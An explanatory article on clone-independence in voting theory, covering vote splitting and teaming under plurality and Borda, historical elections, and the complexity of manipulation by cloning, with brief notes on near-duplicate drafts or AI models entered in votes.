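# How near-duplicate options can steer a vote, and which voting rules resist it

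## Options, voters and the definition of a clone

A voting rule is a procedure that takes a group of voters' opinions about some options and returns a winner, or several winners if there is a tie. The options may be candidates for office, drafts of a text, spending plans, AI models or anything else a group can vote on. Under several common rules, the winner depends on how many similar options are on the ballot, so adding a close copy of an existing option can make a different option win even if no voter changes their mind. Social choice theory, the field that studies voting rules, uses the term "independence of clones" for the property of being free from this defect.

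Tideman's *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987) introduced the property with a story from his childhood. When he was twelve, he and a girl named Michelle were candidates for class treasurer. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Michelle and Charlotte together received 23 votes, ten more than Tideman. If all of Charlotte's voters would otherwise have chosen Michelle, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13. We can't tell from the vote count whether they would have, because each pupil named only a favourite. To determine exactly how Charlotte's nomination affected the result, we would need to know or assume how each pupil ranked all three candidates.

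### Rankings, margins and two rules

A ranking puts the options in order from best to worst for one voter. It is complete (of any two options, one stands above the other) and transitive (if x stands above y and y above z, then x stands above z). A profile is the list of all voters' rankings. Most rules treat voters alike, so it is enough to record how many voters hold each ranking, as in this profile of twelve voters, which Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) use in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*:

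| Voters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a1 | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a1 |
| 3 | c | a1 | b |

The majority margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Here eight voters prefer a1 to b and four prefer b to a1, a margin of 4. Nine voters against three prefer b to c, a margin of 6, and seven against five prefer c to a1, a margin of 2. Every option therefore loses to some other option. A loop of majority preferences like this one, among three or more options, is called a majority cycle. It comes from combining the voters' rankings, none of which is circular.

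A Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority comparisons. The profile above has none. If two of the four voters in the middle row swapped c and a1, a1 would become a Condorcet winner, beating c by 7 to 5 and b by 8 to 4.

Under the plurality rule each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Applied to rankings, this means counting first places, and a1 wins with 5 against 4 for b and 3 for c. The Borda rule, from Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. With n options, a voter gives n − 1 points to their top option, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0, which amounts to one point for every option ranked below. In the profile above:

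- a1 scores 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13
- b scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13
- c scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10

So a1 and b tie. Adding up each option's margins over all the others gives the same order: 4 − 2 = 2 for a1, 6 − 4 = 2 for b, and 2 − 6 = −4 for c.

The voting rule can change the winner even when no option has been copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* begins with an example in which 21 voters rank four options. Plurality elects an option that 13 voters rank last, Borda elects another, and a third is the Condorcet winner.

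Voters can misreport their rankings to get a better result, and a large literature studies this. When Tideman compares rules, he treats the reported rankings as the true ones, though he grants that they may not be. In all the examples that follow, voters likewise rank honestly, and only the list of options changes.

### Clone sets and independence of clones

Tideman calls a group of two or more options, but not every option on the ballot, a set of clones if no voter ranks an outside option between two members or tied with a member. For strict rankings, this means that if x and y belong to the set and z does not, each voter prefers x to z if and only if they prefer y to z. Each voter may rank the members in any order among themselves. For a pair of options, *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) gives an equivalent test: their positions must differ by exactly one in every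 voter's ranking.

The twelve-voter profile above is really a reduced version. Berker and colleagues start from four options:

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a1 | a2 | b | c |
| 2 | a2 | a1 | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a2 | a1 |
| 3 | c | a2 | a1 | b |

Every voter ranks a1 and a2 next to each other, so the two form a clone set, the only one in the profile. Nine of the twelve voters also rank b and c next to each other, but the three in the last row put a1 and a2 between them. Even one such voter would stop b and c from being a clone set, so they are at best near-duplicates.

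Because no voter ranks another option between a1 and a2, they have the same margins against the other options. Each beats b by 4 and loses to c by 2. The only new information from adding a2 is its result against a1, which it beats by nine votes to three. However, two options can have equal margins against every other option without being clones. If one voter ranks x, z, y and another ranks y, z, x, then x and y both tie with z, but neither voter ranks x and y next to each other.

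A rule is independent of clones if two conditions hold whenever one member of a clone set leaves the ballot:

1. Some member of the set wins before the removal if and only if some remaining member wins after it.
2. An option outside the set wins before the removal if and only if it wins after it.

Let f(P) be the set of winners that the rule picks from profile P, K the clone set, x the member that leaves, and P − x the profile without x. The conditions are: K ∩ f(P) is non-empty if and only if (K without x) ∩ f(P − x) is non-empty; and for every z outside K, z is in f(P) if and only if z is in f(P − x). Because each is an if-and-only-if statement, they cover adding a clone as well as removing one. They do not specify which member of a winning clone set should win.

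Plurality violates both conditions on the four-option profile. Option b wins with 4 first places, against 3 for a1, 3 for c and 2 for a2. If a2 is removed and voters keep the other three options in the same order, its two first places pass to a1, which then wins with 5, against 4 for b and 3 for c. The clone set therefore loses with two members on the ballot but wins with one, and b, which is outside the set, wins only when a2 is on the ballot.

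Borda also fails, but here the extra copy helps its own side, whereas under plurality it made that side lose. With all four options, a2 wins outright with 22 points, ahead of b and c with 17 each and a1 with 16. Without a2, a1 and b tie at 13. A member of the clone set is among the winners both times, as required, but b is a winner only when a2 is absent, which the condition on outside options forbids.

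The school election also fits this pattern if, as Tideman explicitly supposes, each of Charlotte's voters ranked Michelle second and each of Michelle's voters ranked Charlotte second. Tideman's own 13 voters ranked him first, so they must have placed the two girls next to each other below him. Michelle and Charlotte are then clones, and Michelle wins if Charlotte is removed. If Tideman's voters also preferred Michelle to Charlotte, Michelle was the Condorcet winner, beating him 23 to 13 and Charlotte 25 to 11.

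### Similar to voters, or similar on paper

The definition doesn't refer to what the options contain. Tideman reasoned that if no voter separates the members of a set, the rankings are consistent with those members lying arbitrarily close together in some "shared perceptual space" in which voters place the options. However, the same rankings can also come from options that nobody would confuse.

Delemazure analyses profiles in which all voters share one ranking, so any two neighbours in that ranking are clones. Suppose every member of a town council ranks a swimming pool first, a tax cut second and a car park third. The pool and the tax cut form a clone set. They still do if half the council holds the reverse ranking, because reversing a ranking keeps neighbours next to each other. The condition is especially easy to meet with three options, since two of them are clones whenever no voter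 ranks the third between them.

The opposite mismatch, where nearly identical options are not clones, is probably more important in practice. Two drafts of a charter might be identical except that one has "shall" where the other has "should". A voter who cares about that word may well rank a third draft below the stronger version but above the weaker one. If even one voter does this, the two drafts are not clones.

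In a large electorate, at least one voter will almost certainly rank another option between two similar ones. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, use the 2000 presidential election in Florida as an example. Under plurality, George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore, and Ralph Nader took 97,488. Holliday and Pacuit imagine ranked ballots on which all Bush and Nader voters put Gore second and all Gore voters put Nader second. Gore and Nader are then clones, and Gore wins once Nader is off the ballot. But they add that some real ballots would surely have ranked Bush between Gore and Nader, and a single one among some 5.9 million would have meant that the two were not clones. Delemazure likewise considers exact clones unlikely in any large political election.

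A guarantee about clone sets therefore covers some pairs that nobody would call copies, and it may not apply to pairs that are copies in the ordinary sense. Delemazure points to work on AI alignment by Procaccia and colleagues that instead defines approximate clones by content, as options with similar features. This definition is closer to the everyday idea of a copy, but someone has to decide which features count, whereas Tideman's definition needs only the ballots.

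### Arrow's independence condition

Independence of clones is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a more famous requirement that the economist Kenneth Arrow made part of his impossibility theorem of 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the standard version, which compares two profiles that have the same options but may differ in how voters rank them. If every voter ranks x against z the same way in both profiles, the group's ranking of x against z must also be the same in both. Independence of clones instead keeps the voters' opinions fixed and varies the list of options.

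Borda violates Arrow's condition in an example with three voters. If their rankings are xyz, yzx and zxy, all three options score 3 points. If the voters then move only y, the rankings can become yxz, zxy and yzx. Each voter still has x and z in the same order, but z now scores 3 and x scores 2, so they are no longer tied.

Arrow may have contributed to the confusion. He motivated his condition with an election in which a candidate dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters ranked the dead candidate. In this example, the list of candidates gets shorter while voters' opinions stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example apparently does not fit his condition, and cites Hansson (1973) for the view that Arrow mistook his condition for another, though Bordes and Tideman (1991) disagree.

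Even taken literally, the story's requirement that removing a losing option should never change the winner is far stronger than independence of clones. In the three-option profile of a1, b and c, no rule that follows the majority whenever two options are left can meet it. If the rule elects a1 from the three, removing b leaves c to beat a1 by 7 to 5. If it elects b, removing c leaves a1 to beat b by 8 to 4, and if it elects c, removing a1 leaves b to beat c by 9 to 3. Independence of clones places no constraint on this choice, since no two of the three options are clones. Because it is limited to clones, several workable rules satisfy it, while Arrow proved that with more than two options no procedure can meet his condition together with a few other mild-looking ones. However, it gives no protection against added options that are not clones.

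### Where the list of options comes from

Arrow's question arises only once the options and the voters are settled, and Berker and colleagues observe that most research on social choice still treats the set of options as fixed. This simplification is tolerable for public elections because parties usually keep candidates with similar supporters from standing against one another. Tideman points out that this also denies voters a choice between those candidates.

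The simplification is much harder to defend when the options are texts or software. Berker and colleagues note that it is easy to submit a near-duplicate of an existing draft when an organisation votes on its guiding principles, or to enter a second version of a model, with slightly different fine-tuning, in a public ranking of AI systems. In such votes, the list of options depends on who can write and enter new ones. Such a person or system can be called a generator. Tideman was a generator at twelve, when he could make only one nomination and had to guess how his classmates would vote. A language model that drafts charter texts can produce hundreds of variants in an afternoon, and whoever runs it can submit the ones most likely to change the result.

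## How copies change a result under plurality and Borda

The option someone should copy to steer a vote depends on the voting rule. In the four-option profile above, an extra copy made its own side lose under plurality because copies divide first places, an effect known as vote splitting. Under Borda, the extra copy helped its side because an option earns a point for every copy ranked below it, which is known as teaming. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, therefore call plurality "clone-negative" and Borda "clone-positive".

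To make a beat b, a generator would therefore copy b under plurality and a under Borda. In both cases the copies are decoys, meant to change which other option wins. How many decoys it takes, and whether any number is enough, depends on how voters rank the copies among themselves, which the definition of a clone set does not specify.

### Vote splitting under plurality

Suppose a share s of the voters rank b first and a smaller share t rank a first, so that b wins. Now replace b with K copies, counting b itself as one of them. By the definition of a clone set, everyone who had b in first place now has one of the copies there, and everyone who had a in first place still does. The copies share s between them and a keeps t. If b's supporters divide evenly, each copy gets s/K, and a wins when

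s/K < t, which is the same as K > s/t.

If 70% of voters support the copied option and 30% support a, s/t is 7/3. With two copies on the ballot, counting the original, each gets 35% and still beats a. With three, each gets about 23% and a wins, so the generator only has to add two options.

An even split among the copies is the best case for a. In general, a wins only if every copy gets less than t of the vote, so the result depends on the most popular copy. If a share q of b's supporters put the same copy first, that copy gets at least qs of the vote, and a loses whenever qs exceeds t, no matter how many other copies there are. In the election with 70% against 30%, this happens when q exceeds 3/7. So if 43% of b's supporters choose one copy, a copy of b wins even if the other 57% are split among a hundred others.

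A close race requires much more agreement among the majority's voters. In an example from *Independence of clone alternatives* on Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, A leads B by 55% to 45% until B's supporters nominate a lookalike of A. The lookalike takes 25 of A's 55 points, and B wins with 45% against 30% for A and 25% for the lookalike. To prevent this, about 82% of A's original supporters would have had to choose the same one of the two.

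In *Cloning in Elections*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2014) study what copying can achieve when nobody controls how voters order the copies. If voters happen to order them in the way that best suits the manipulator, copying can make a losing option win or tie under plurality if and only if at least one voter ranks that option first. For each option that is ahead, the manipulator divides its first-place votes by the preferred option's, rounds up, and makes that many copies. One supporter among a thousand voters is enough in principle, though the rivals would then need almost a thousand copies between them.

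They then let each voter order the copies at random, with every order equally likely, as might happen if nobody could tell the copies apart. For any probability below 100%, some number of copies gives the preferred option at least a tie with that probability. Their proof uses a very large number because they aim to leave every copy with at most one first place. If a single rival has 70 supporters and the manipulator wants a 90% chance of success, their formula gives 24,150 copies of the rival. They don't claim this is the minimum, and far fewer are enough when the preferred option has 30 supporters. With four copies, the rival's 70 voters give each copy 17.5 first places on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. A copy would have to be more than three standard deviations above that average to reach 30.

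Adding copies cannot guarantee that the manipulation succeeds, no matter how many are added. If all voters rank the copies in the same order, the top copy keeps every first place that the original had, and the manipulation fails. A party that holds a primary before a plurality election is trying to produce this kind of agreement.

### Oregon in 1934 and Mahasamund in 2014

Berker and colleagues open with the example of Oregon's November 1934 election for governor. State senator Joe Dunne had narrowly beaten Peter Zimmerman in the Republican primary, but Zimmerman then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes, against 95,519 for Zimmerman and 86,923 for Dunne.

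Zimmerman and Dunne together had 182,442 votes, about 61% of the total for the three men. This was 1.56 times Martin's vote, less than double, so an even split would put both men behind him. The actual split was 52% to 48%, and Martin won. If 64% of Zimmerman and Dunne's combined voters had chosen the same one of the two, he would have become governor.

The totals fit vote splitting but don't prove it, because the ballots recorded only first choices, as in Tideman's school election. If Dunne had withdrawn and all his supporters had voted for one of the other two, Zimmerman would have needed 54,041 of them, or 62%, to beat Martin. If Zimmerman had stayed out instead, Dunne would have needed 66% of Zimmerman's supporters. Both figures seem quite attainable for two Republicans, but the two had just fought each other in a primary, and some of their supporters may well have preferred Martin to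 the other Republican. The election also shows that splitting doesn't require a manipulator, since Zimmerman was not a decoy and finished ahead of his party's official nominee.

Other candidates do look like decoys. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2010 New York Times report about a Republican operative who recruited drifters and homeless people to run as Green Party candidates. He freely admitted that they might take votes from the Democrats.

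India's 2014 parliamentary election had a cruder case, in which a candidate's name was copied. In the Mahasamund constituency, in the state of Chhattisgarh, Ajit Jogi of the Congress party faced Chandu Lal Sahu of the BJP. Deccan Herald's *Ajit Jogi to take on Chandu Bhaiya with 10 namesakes* counted ten independents with the same or almost the same name as the BJP candidate: six called Chandu Lal Sahu, one Chandoo Lal Sahu and three Chandu Ram Sahu. According to the newspaper, Jogi's camp had brought them in. NDTV's *Election Results 2014* (2014) reported after the count that the BJP had made the same accusation and complained to the Election Commission.

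The BJP's Sahu still won, by 503,514 votes to 502,297, a margin of 1,217, according to The Hitavada's *Straight fight between BJP, Congress in Mahasamund*. The next three candidates were all men named Chandu Lal Sahu, who won thousands of votes, according to NDTV.

Most of those votes were probably mistakes, since it is hard to believe that thousands of people preferred an unknown independent to the BJP's candidate for reasons unrelated to his name. If most of them meant to vote for the BJP, Sahu lost more votes to his namesakes than his final margin. He still won because nearly all his supporters found the right name, so q was close to 1.

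Mahasamund is therefore evidence that decoys can draw votes, but weaker evidence about clone sets, which depend on what voters prefer. A different voting rule might not have helped much, because a ranked ballot would have preserved a confused voter's support for the BJP only if that voter had also ranked the real Sahu above Jogi.

### A kind of copy that plurality ignores

A copy never changes a plurality result if every voter ranks it immediately below the original, because the copy gets no first places and every other option keeps the ones it had. In *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (August 2026), Goto shows that immunity to such copies comes close to defining plurality.

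Goto's condition, 1-Clone Invariance, requires that adding such a copy not change the set of winners. The theorem combines it with three other conditions. Anonymity requires a rule to treat all voters alike, and neutrality requires it to treat all options alike. Consistency requires that if two separate groups vote on the same options and some options win in both, exactly those options win when the groups are merged. Among rules for three or more options, plurality is the only one that satisfies all four.

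The proof uses a theorem that Peyton Young proved in 1975, by which the three other conditions leave only scoring rules, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. A scoring rule awards a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. A small case shows how the proof works from there. If one voter ranks a above b and another ranks b above a, the two options tie. Adding a copy a′ immediately below a changes the rankings to a, a′, b and b, a, a′. If the three positions are worth s1, s2 and s3 points, a scores s1 + s2 and b scores s1 + s3, so they still tie only if s2 = s3.

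Goto extends this to any number of options by using longer loops of voters, and finds that every position below first must be worth the same. First place must also be worth more than the rest, because otherwise a′ would do at least as well as a and would join the winners. Only plurality meets both conditions. Borda fails because, with three options, second place is worth 1 point and third place is worth 0.

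The theorem covers only copies that every voter ranks just below the original. Such copies can't split the vote because all voters agree on the order, so the theorem is consistent with the usual view that plurality is vulnerable to copies. Economists had already characterized plurality by a stronger condition, which requires a rule to ignore any option that every voter ranks below some other option. Goto shows that it is enough to require this for copies. The result doesn't extend to copies that divide the voters. Among scoring rules that can handle four or more options, Goto finds that only the trivial rule, which always elects every option, resists such copies.

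### Teaming under Borda

Copies that don't affect a plurality result strongly affect a Borda result. Tideman pointed out that an option gains on its rivals under Borda when every voter ranks a copy immediately below it. To measure the gain, suppose a share p of the voters prefer a to b, and a generator adds k decoys directly below a on every ballot. There are now k + 2 options, so first place is worth k + 1 points.

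| Share of voters | Ranking | Points for a | Points for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | a, decoys, b | k + 1 | 0 |
| 1 − p | b, a, decoys | k | k + 1 |

On average, a gets p(k + 1) + (1 − p)k points per voter, which simplifies to k + p. The average for b is (1 − p)(k + 1), or k + 1 − p(k + 1). So a beats b when

k + p > k + 1 − p(k + 1), which is the same as p > 1/(k + 2).

Without decoys, a needs a majority. With one decoy it needs more than a third of the voters, and with nine it needs more than an eleventh. If 10 of 100 voters prefer a, for example, nine decoys let it win by 910 points to 900. No decoy can win, because every voter ranks a above all of them.

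In Electowiki's example with one decoy, an option that only 34% of the voters prefer beats one that 66% prefer. Electowiki adds that enough decoys can overturn any landslide, as long as at least one voter prefers the loser. This matches the formula, by which N − 1 decoys are enough if a has one supporter among N voters.

Elkind and colleagues show that, if the voters happen to order the copies favourably, copying can make an option win under Borda if and only if no other option ranks above it on every ballot. This is a much weaker requirement than the one for plurality, where the option needs at least one first place. Under Borda, an option that is nobody's favourite can still win with enough copies.

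Electowiki also argues that a faction can exploit Borda without knowing voters' preferences, by nominating as many similar options as possible. This is only partly right, because the derivation assumed that all voters rank the decoys below a, and the result changes a great deal if they don't.

### When voters disagree about the decoys

Now suppose the decoys are still next to option a on every ballot, but some voters rank some of the decoys above a. Let θ be the share of voters who rank option a above a given decoy, averaged over all the decoys. In the previous case, θ was 1.

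On average, a now gets p points from b and kθ points from the decoys. The score of b hasn't changed, because anyone who prefers b to a also prefers it to every decoy. The gap between a and b is therefore

(p + kθ) − (1 − p)(k + 1) = (2p − 1) + k(p + θ − 1).

The term 2p − 1 is the gap without decoys, which is negative if a has only a minority. Each decoy adds p + θ − 1 to the gap, so enough decoys can make a minority option win if p exceeds 1 − θ, but no number will otherwise. The number of decoys must exceed (1 − 2p)/(p + θ − 1). The table gives the smallest number that lets a beat b outright.

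| Voters who prefer a to b | θ = 1 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | never |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | 5 | never | never |
| 20% | 4 | 7 | never | never | never |
| 10% | 9 | never | never | never | never |

Under Borda, a tiny minority can overturn any landslide, but only if practically everyone considers the decoys worse than the option they copy. An option with 40% support can win despite a good deal of disagreement about its decoys, but one with 10% support can't win if only 90% of voters prefer it to each decoy.

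At θ = 1/2, the condition p > 1 − θ means that option a must already have a majority. The gap becomes (2p − 1)(1 + k/2), so each decoy widens the lead but never reverses it, and copying cannot help option a beat a single rival.

This doesn't settle whether a's side can win, because a decoy might win instead. For any two members of the clone set, the share of voters who prefer the first to the second and the share who prefer the second to the first add up to 1, so the average θ across all members is exactly 1/2. If a's θ is below 1/2, some other member's is above 1/2, and that member beats b if its θ is high enough. The copies fail to help a's side only if no member's θ exceeds 1 − p.

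### Copying a third option

Under Borda a generator can also change the winner by copying an option that is neither the one it wants to help nor the one it wants to defeat. When a new option c enters, a gains one point from each voter who prefers a to c, and b gains one from each voter who prefers b to c. As a share of the voters, the gap between a and b shifts by

(share who prefer a to c) − (share who prefer b to c).

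Voters who rank c below both a and b give each of them a point, and voters who rank c above both give them nothing. Neither group changes the gap between a and b, so the shift depends only on voters who rank c between them. It equals the share with the ranking a, c, b minus the share with the ranking b, c, a, ignoring any other options on the ballot. A copy of c is ranked next to c on every ballot, so it shifts the gap by the same amount, and five copies shift it by five times as much.

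The earlier formula is a special case in which a share θ of voters prefer a to an average decoy and a share 1 − p prefer b to it. The shift is then θ − (1 − p) = p + θ − 1.

One of Tideman's examples, which he numbers 2, lets us check the rule on an actual profile. It has 48 voters and five options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
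| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

Here v and w form a clone set, and so do y and z. With all five options on the ballot, y wins with 103 points, followed by z with 101, x with 94, v with 92 and w with 90. Removing w, the last-place option, changes the winner to x, with 79 points against 72 for y, 70 for z and 67 for v.

According to the rule, adding w should shift the gap between x and y towards y by the number of voters who prefer y to w minus the number who prefer x to w, which is 31 − 15 = 16 points. The gap does shift by 16 points, from 7 in favour of x to 9 in favour of y. The whole shift comes from the 16 voters in the last row, who rank y above w and w above x. No voter ranks the three in the opposite order.

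Because v is a clone of w, it has the same effect. With only x, y and z on the ballot, x leads y by 64 points to 41. Adding v cuts the lead from 23 points to 7, and adding w as well puts x 9 points behind y. A generator that starts with x, y, z and v could therefore make y win by adding one copy of v, an option with no chance of winning, without changing x or y.

Electowiki calls it "crowding" when A would win but adding a copy of B makes C win instead. Its example is Copeland's method, which ranks options by their head-to-head wins and losses. It describes Borda only as rewarding teaming, but Tideman's example shows that Borda is also vulnerable to crowding.

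This widens the choice of what to copy. To help a against b, a generator can copy any option that more voters rank below a and above b than below b and above a. But a copy that moves a past b may also move another option past a. In the example, z finishes only two points behind y.

### Agreement and disagreement among voters

Vote splitting depends on voters disagreeing about which member of the clone set is better, while teaming depends on them agreeing. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters prefer b to a and the other 40 prefer a to b. To try to make a the winner, a generator can add one copy, either of b under plurality or of a under Borda.

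| Rule and copy | All voters order the two clones alike | Voters divide evenly over them |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, copy of b | b wins, 60 to 40 | a wins with 40; b and its copy get 30 each |
| Borda, copy of a | a wins, 140 to 120 | b wins with 120; a and its copy get 90 each |

So the copy works under plurality when voters disagree about the order and under Borda when they agree. (In the plurality case only the order among b's own supporters matters, since the other voters' first places go to a.)

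An exact duplicate is effective at changing the result under one of these rules but usually not under the other. If voters can't tell two texts apart and order them at random, they will divide roughly evenly. This does the most damage under plurality and almost none under Borda, unless the vote is so close that chance decides it. But voters may instead rank identical texts in the order they appear on the ballot. Everyone then agrees on the order, so the duplicate is effective under Borda but not under plurality.

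Under Borda, a generator can easily get voters to agree that its preferred option is better than the decoys by making the decoys slightly but plainly worse. For a draft charter, it could add a clumsy or redundant sentence to each copy of the preferred text. Splitting a rival's vote under plurality probably takes more skill, because a copy that everyone considers worse than the original takes no first places from it. The copies must appeal to different parts of the rival's support, and finding such versions may take some searching.

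Electowiki mentions an argument that clone-negative rules such as plurality, where copies hurt their own side, are less bad than rules such as Borda, where copies help it. Under plurality, a candidate who splits a side's vote has a reason to withdraw, while under Borda the result may depend on which side enters the most copies. The argument works for candidates who care about their own side, but not for decoys that an opponent has entered to split the vote.

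The Electowiki page says that factions have used teaming in Borda elections, but it offers thin evidence, a 2007 mailing-list post about student government.

### Runoffs, double votes and veto

Small changes to the ballot or the count can reverse the effect of copies. Many elections add a runoff to plurality, a second round between the top two options. Elkind and colleagues give an example with 17 voters. Eight rank c first. The other nine rank c last, and three of them rank a first, three b and three d. Option c reaches the runoff but loses 9 to 8.

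Suppose a second copy of c enters and c's supporters divide four and four between the copies. Both copies are ahead of the options with three first places, so they face each other in the runoff. Dividing c's supporters therefore guarantees that a copy of c wins, even though every other option would have beaten c head to head.

Copies can also help an option when each voter has two votes. In another example from the same paper, a website asks consumers to vote for their two favourite cameras. 60% prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and 40% have the reverse order. Nikon wins because everyone votes for it. If the site lists two similar Sony models instead of one, the Sony supporters are likely to give both votes to them. Each Sony model then gets votes from 60% of consumers, while Nikon's share drops to 40%.

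Veto voting is more vulnerable than any of these. The winner is the option that the fewest voters rank last. Berker and colleagues mention that copies help the option they resemble under this rule, because they divide its last places. This effect is the reverse of the one under plurality, and with the same numbers as before, three copies are again enough. If 70 of 100 voters rank c last and 30 rank b last, three copies of c split the 70 last places, so at least one copy has 23 or fewer and beats b.

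Unlike the result for plurality, this one doesn't require an even split. If the 70 voters all put the same copy last, the other two copies have no last places, so two copies would have been enough. Elkind and colleagues prove that copying can put any losing option among the winners. If L voters rank the option last, L + 1 copies guarantee that at least one copy has no last places, however the voters order the copies, and that copy is then among the winners.

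## What a system that writes the options needs to succeed

Anyone who wants to steer a vote with copies has to decide which options to copy and how many times, usually without knowing how voters will order the copies. Elkind and colleagues modeled this decision formally from a campaign manager's point of view, and studied when cloning can work and how hard it is to find the cheapest way to do it. Earlier researchers had mostly treated cloning as an abuse that a good voting rule should prevent.

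### The model and its definitions of success

The manager knows every voter's ranking and has a preferred option that isn't among the winners. They can replace any option with a block of clones. Each voter puts the whole block where the original stood and orders the clones inside it. The manager has a budget, and the price of each extra clone may differ from option to option. Most of the results concern two simple cases, one where clones are free and one where they all cost the same.

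Success is hard to define because the same clones can change the result under one ordering but not another. The model therefore assumes that voters order each block of clones at random, as in the plurality result described earlier. A cloning is q-successful if a clone of the preferred option wins with a probability of at least q. If q = 1, the cloning has to work however the voters order the clones. At the other extreme, written 0+, it only has to work for one set of orderings, which is the same as letting the manager dictate the order on every ballot. An election authority that wants to rule out all manipulation should care about 0+, while a manager who must be certain of success should care about q = 1.

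Two assumptions in the model make it easier for the manager to succeed. A tie for first place counts as a win, and so does a win by any clone of the preferred option. The second assumption is reasonable for a company that sells two versions of a drink, but less so for a politician whose clone is another person recruited to stand on the same platform. If only the original's victory counted, and the rule treated all options alike, k clones of the preferred option would divide the chance of success by k.

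### Which elections copies can change

Under k-approval, each voter gives a point to each of their top k options, so the camera vote above was 2-approval. Maximin elects the option that gets the most votes in its worst head-to-head comparison. In the table, "easy" means that an algorithm can find the answer in a number of steps that grows moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the election. "Hard" means NP-hard, so no known algorithm is that fast on every election, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

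| Rule | Copying can work, if voters order the clones favourably, when | Copying can work for every order | Cheapest way, with a favourable order and equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | at least one voter ranks the option first | never | easy |
| Veto | always | always | easy |
| Plurality with runoff | two voters rank it first, or one does and it beats or ties another option that has a first place | never | easy |
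| Maximin | no other option is above it on every ballot | never | easy |
| Borda | no other option is above it on every ballot | in some elections | easy |
| k-approval, k at least 2 | no simple test | in some elections | hard |
| Copeland, odd number of voters | no option beats both it and everything it beats | under the same condition | hard |

The runoff result corrects an earlier one. In the 2010 version of the paper, Elkind and colleagues stated that copying could never help an option that loses to every other option head to head. A referee then supplied the 17-voter counterexample described above, in which two copies of such an option face each other in the runoff.

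Plurality and maximin behave very differently when voters order the clones at random, although they look alike in the table. Under plurality, adding enough copies can raise the chance of success to any level below 100%. Under maximin, the copies of a rival must form a majority cycle in which each loses heavily to another, and random orders almost never produce one. Elkind and colleagues tested the most demanding case, in which the preferred option gets only one vote in its worst comparison. With five voters and 20 copies, one trial in a million succeeded, and with seven voters none did, even with 50 copies.

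Copying is hard to plan under k-approval because copies of one option can take points from several others. If a voter ranks a rival first, copies of that rival push other options out of the voter's top k, possibly including the one the manager wants to help. The manager has to find a set of options whose copies take enough points from every rival but not too many from the preferred option. This is hard even with unlimited copies, unless at least one voter ranks the preferred option first. In that case, the manager can copy every other option until no rival has more than one point, provided voters rank the copies in a favourable order.

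### What a hardness result protects against

Researchers have often treated NP-hardness as a defence. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) traces the argument to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi and colleagues, who held that manipulation is a real threat only if the best action is easy to compute. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) reports one justification, that attackers may be software agents with limited computing power and no human intuition.

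However, NP-hardness describes the worst case. Under the usual assumptions, no fast method works for every election, but the election in question may be easy. *Solving Hard Control Problems in Voting Systems via Integer Programming* (2014) reports that a standard optimisation technique solved every test case of some NP-hard manipulation problems on an ordinary personal computer. Those problems involved removing voters or options, so the results are only indirect evidence about copying. *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (2014) cites a proof that, on a standard assumption, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on a number of cases that grows very quickly with their size. Those failures can still be a tiny share of all cases.

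How hard it is to add clones matters even more here. Under Copeland with an odd number of voters, it is hard to find the smallest number of copies that changes the result, but the proof by Elkind and colleagues contains a simple recipe that may use more clones than necessary. With m options on the ballot, replace the preferred option with 2m + 1 clones and each option that it beats with 4m + 1. If there are ten options and the preferred one beats three of them, the recipe uses 21 clones of the preferred option and 41 of each of those three, 144 in all. A clone of the preferred option then wins regardless of how voters order the clones, provided that the preferred option meets the condition in the table.

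Under Borda, finding a affordable set of copies that changes the winner is computationally hard only when copies differ in price. The proof uses an election in which the manager can't copy some options at any price, and pays for the first copy of each of the others but not for later ones. Those prices are plausible for recruiting politicians, but not for a system that can paraphrase any text on the ballot at almost no cost. The hardness results for Borda and Copeland offer little protection against such a system, because they concern the difficulty of limiting spending, which it doesn't need to do.

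### Copies compared with arbitrary additions

In an older problem, control by adding candidates, the new options don't have to resemble existing ones. *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as deciding whether the manager can make a chosen option the sole winner by adding at most k options from a separate pool, given every voter's ranking of all the options on the ballot and in the pool.

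Neither cloning nor control by adding options is a special case of the other. In cloning, each new option must sit next to an existing one on every ballot, but the order in which voters rank the options within that block isn't fixed in advance. In control by adding options, the new options can appear anywhere on the ballots, and the manager knows their positions. This control problem is NP-hard for every rule in the table, including those under which cloning is easy. Elkind and colleagues don't find this surprising, since someone proving hardness can choose positions for the added options that make the problem hard. They also construct an artificial voting rule for which cloning is harder.

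Bui and colleagues show that, under plurality, no fast algorithm can guarantee even an approximately minimal set of additions in every election unless P = NP. A manager therefore can't avoid the hardness result by settling for an approximate solution, though this too is a worst-case result.

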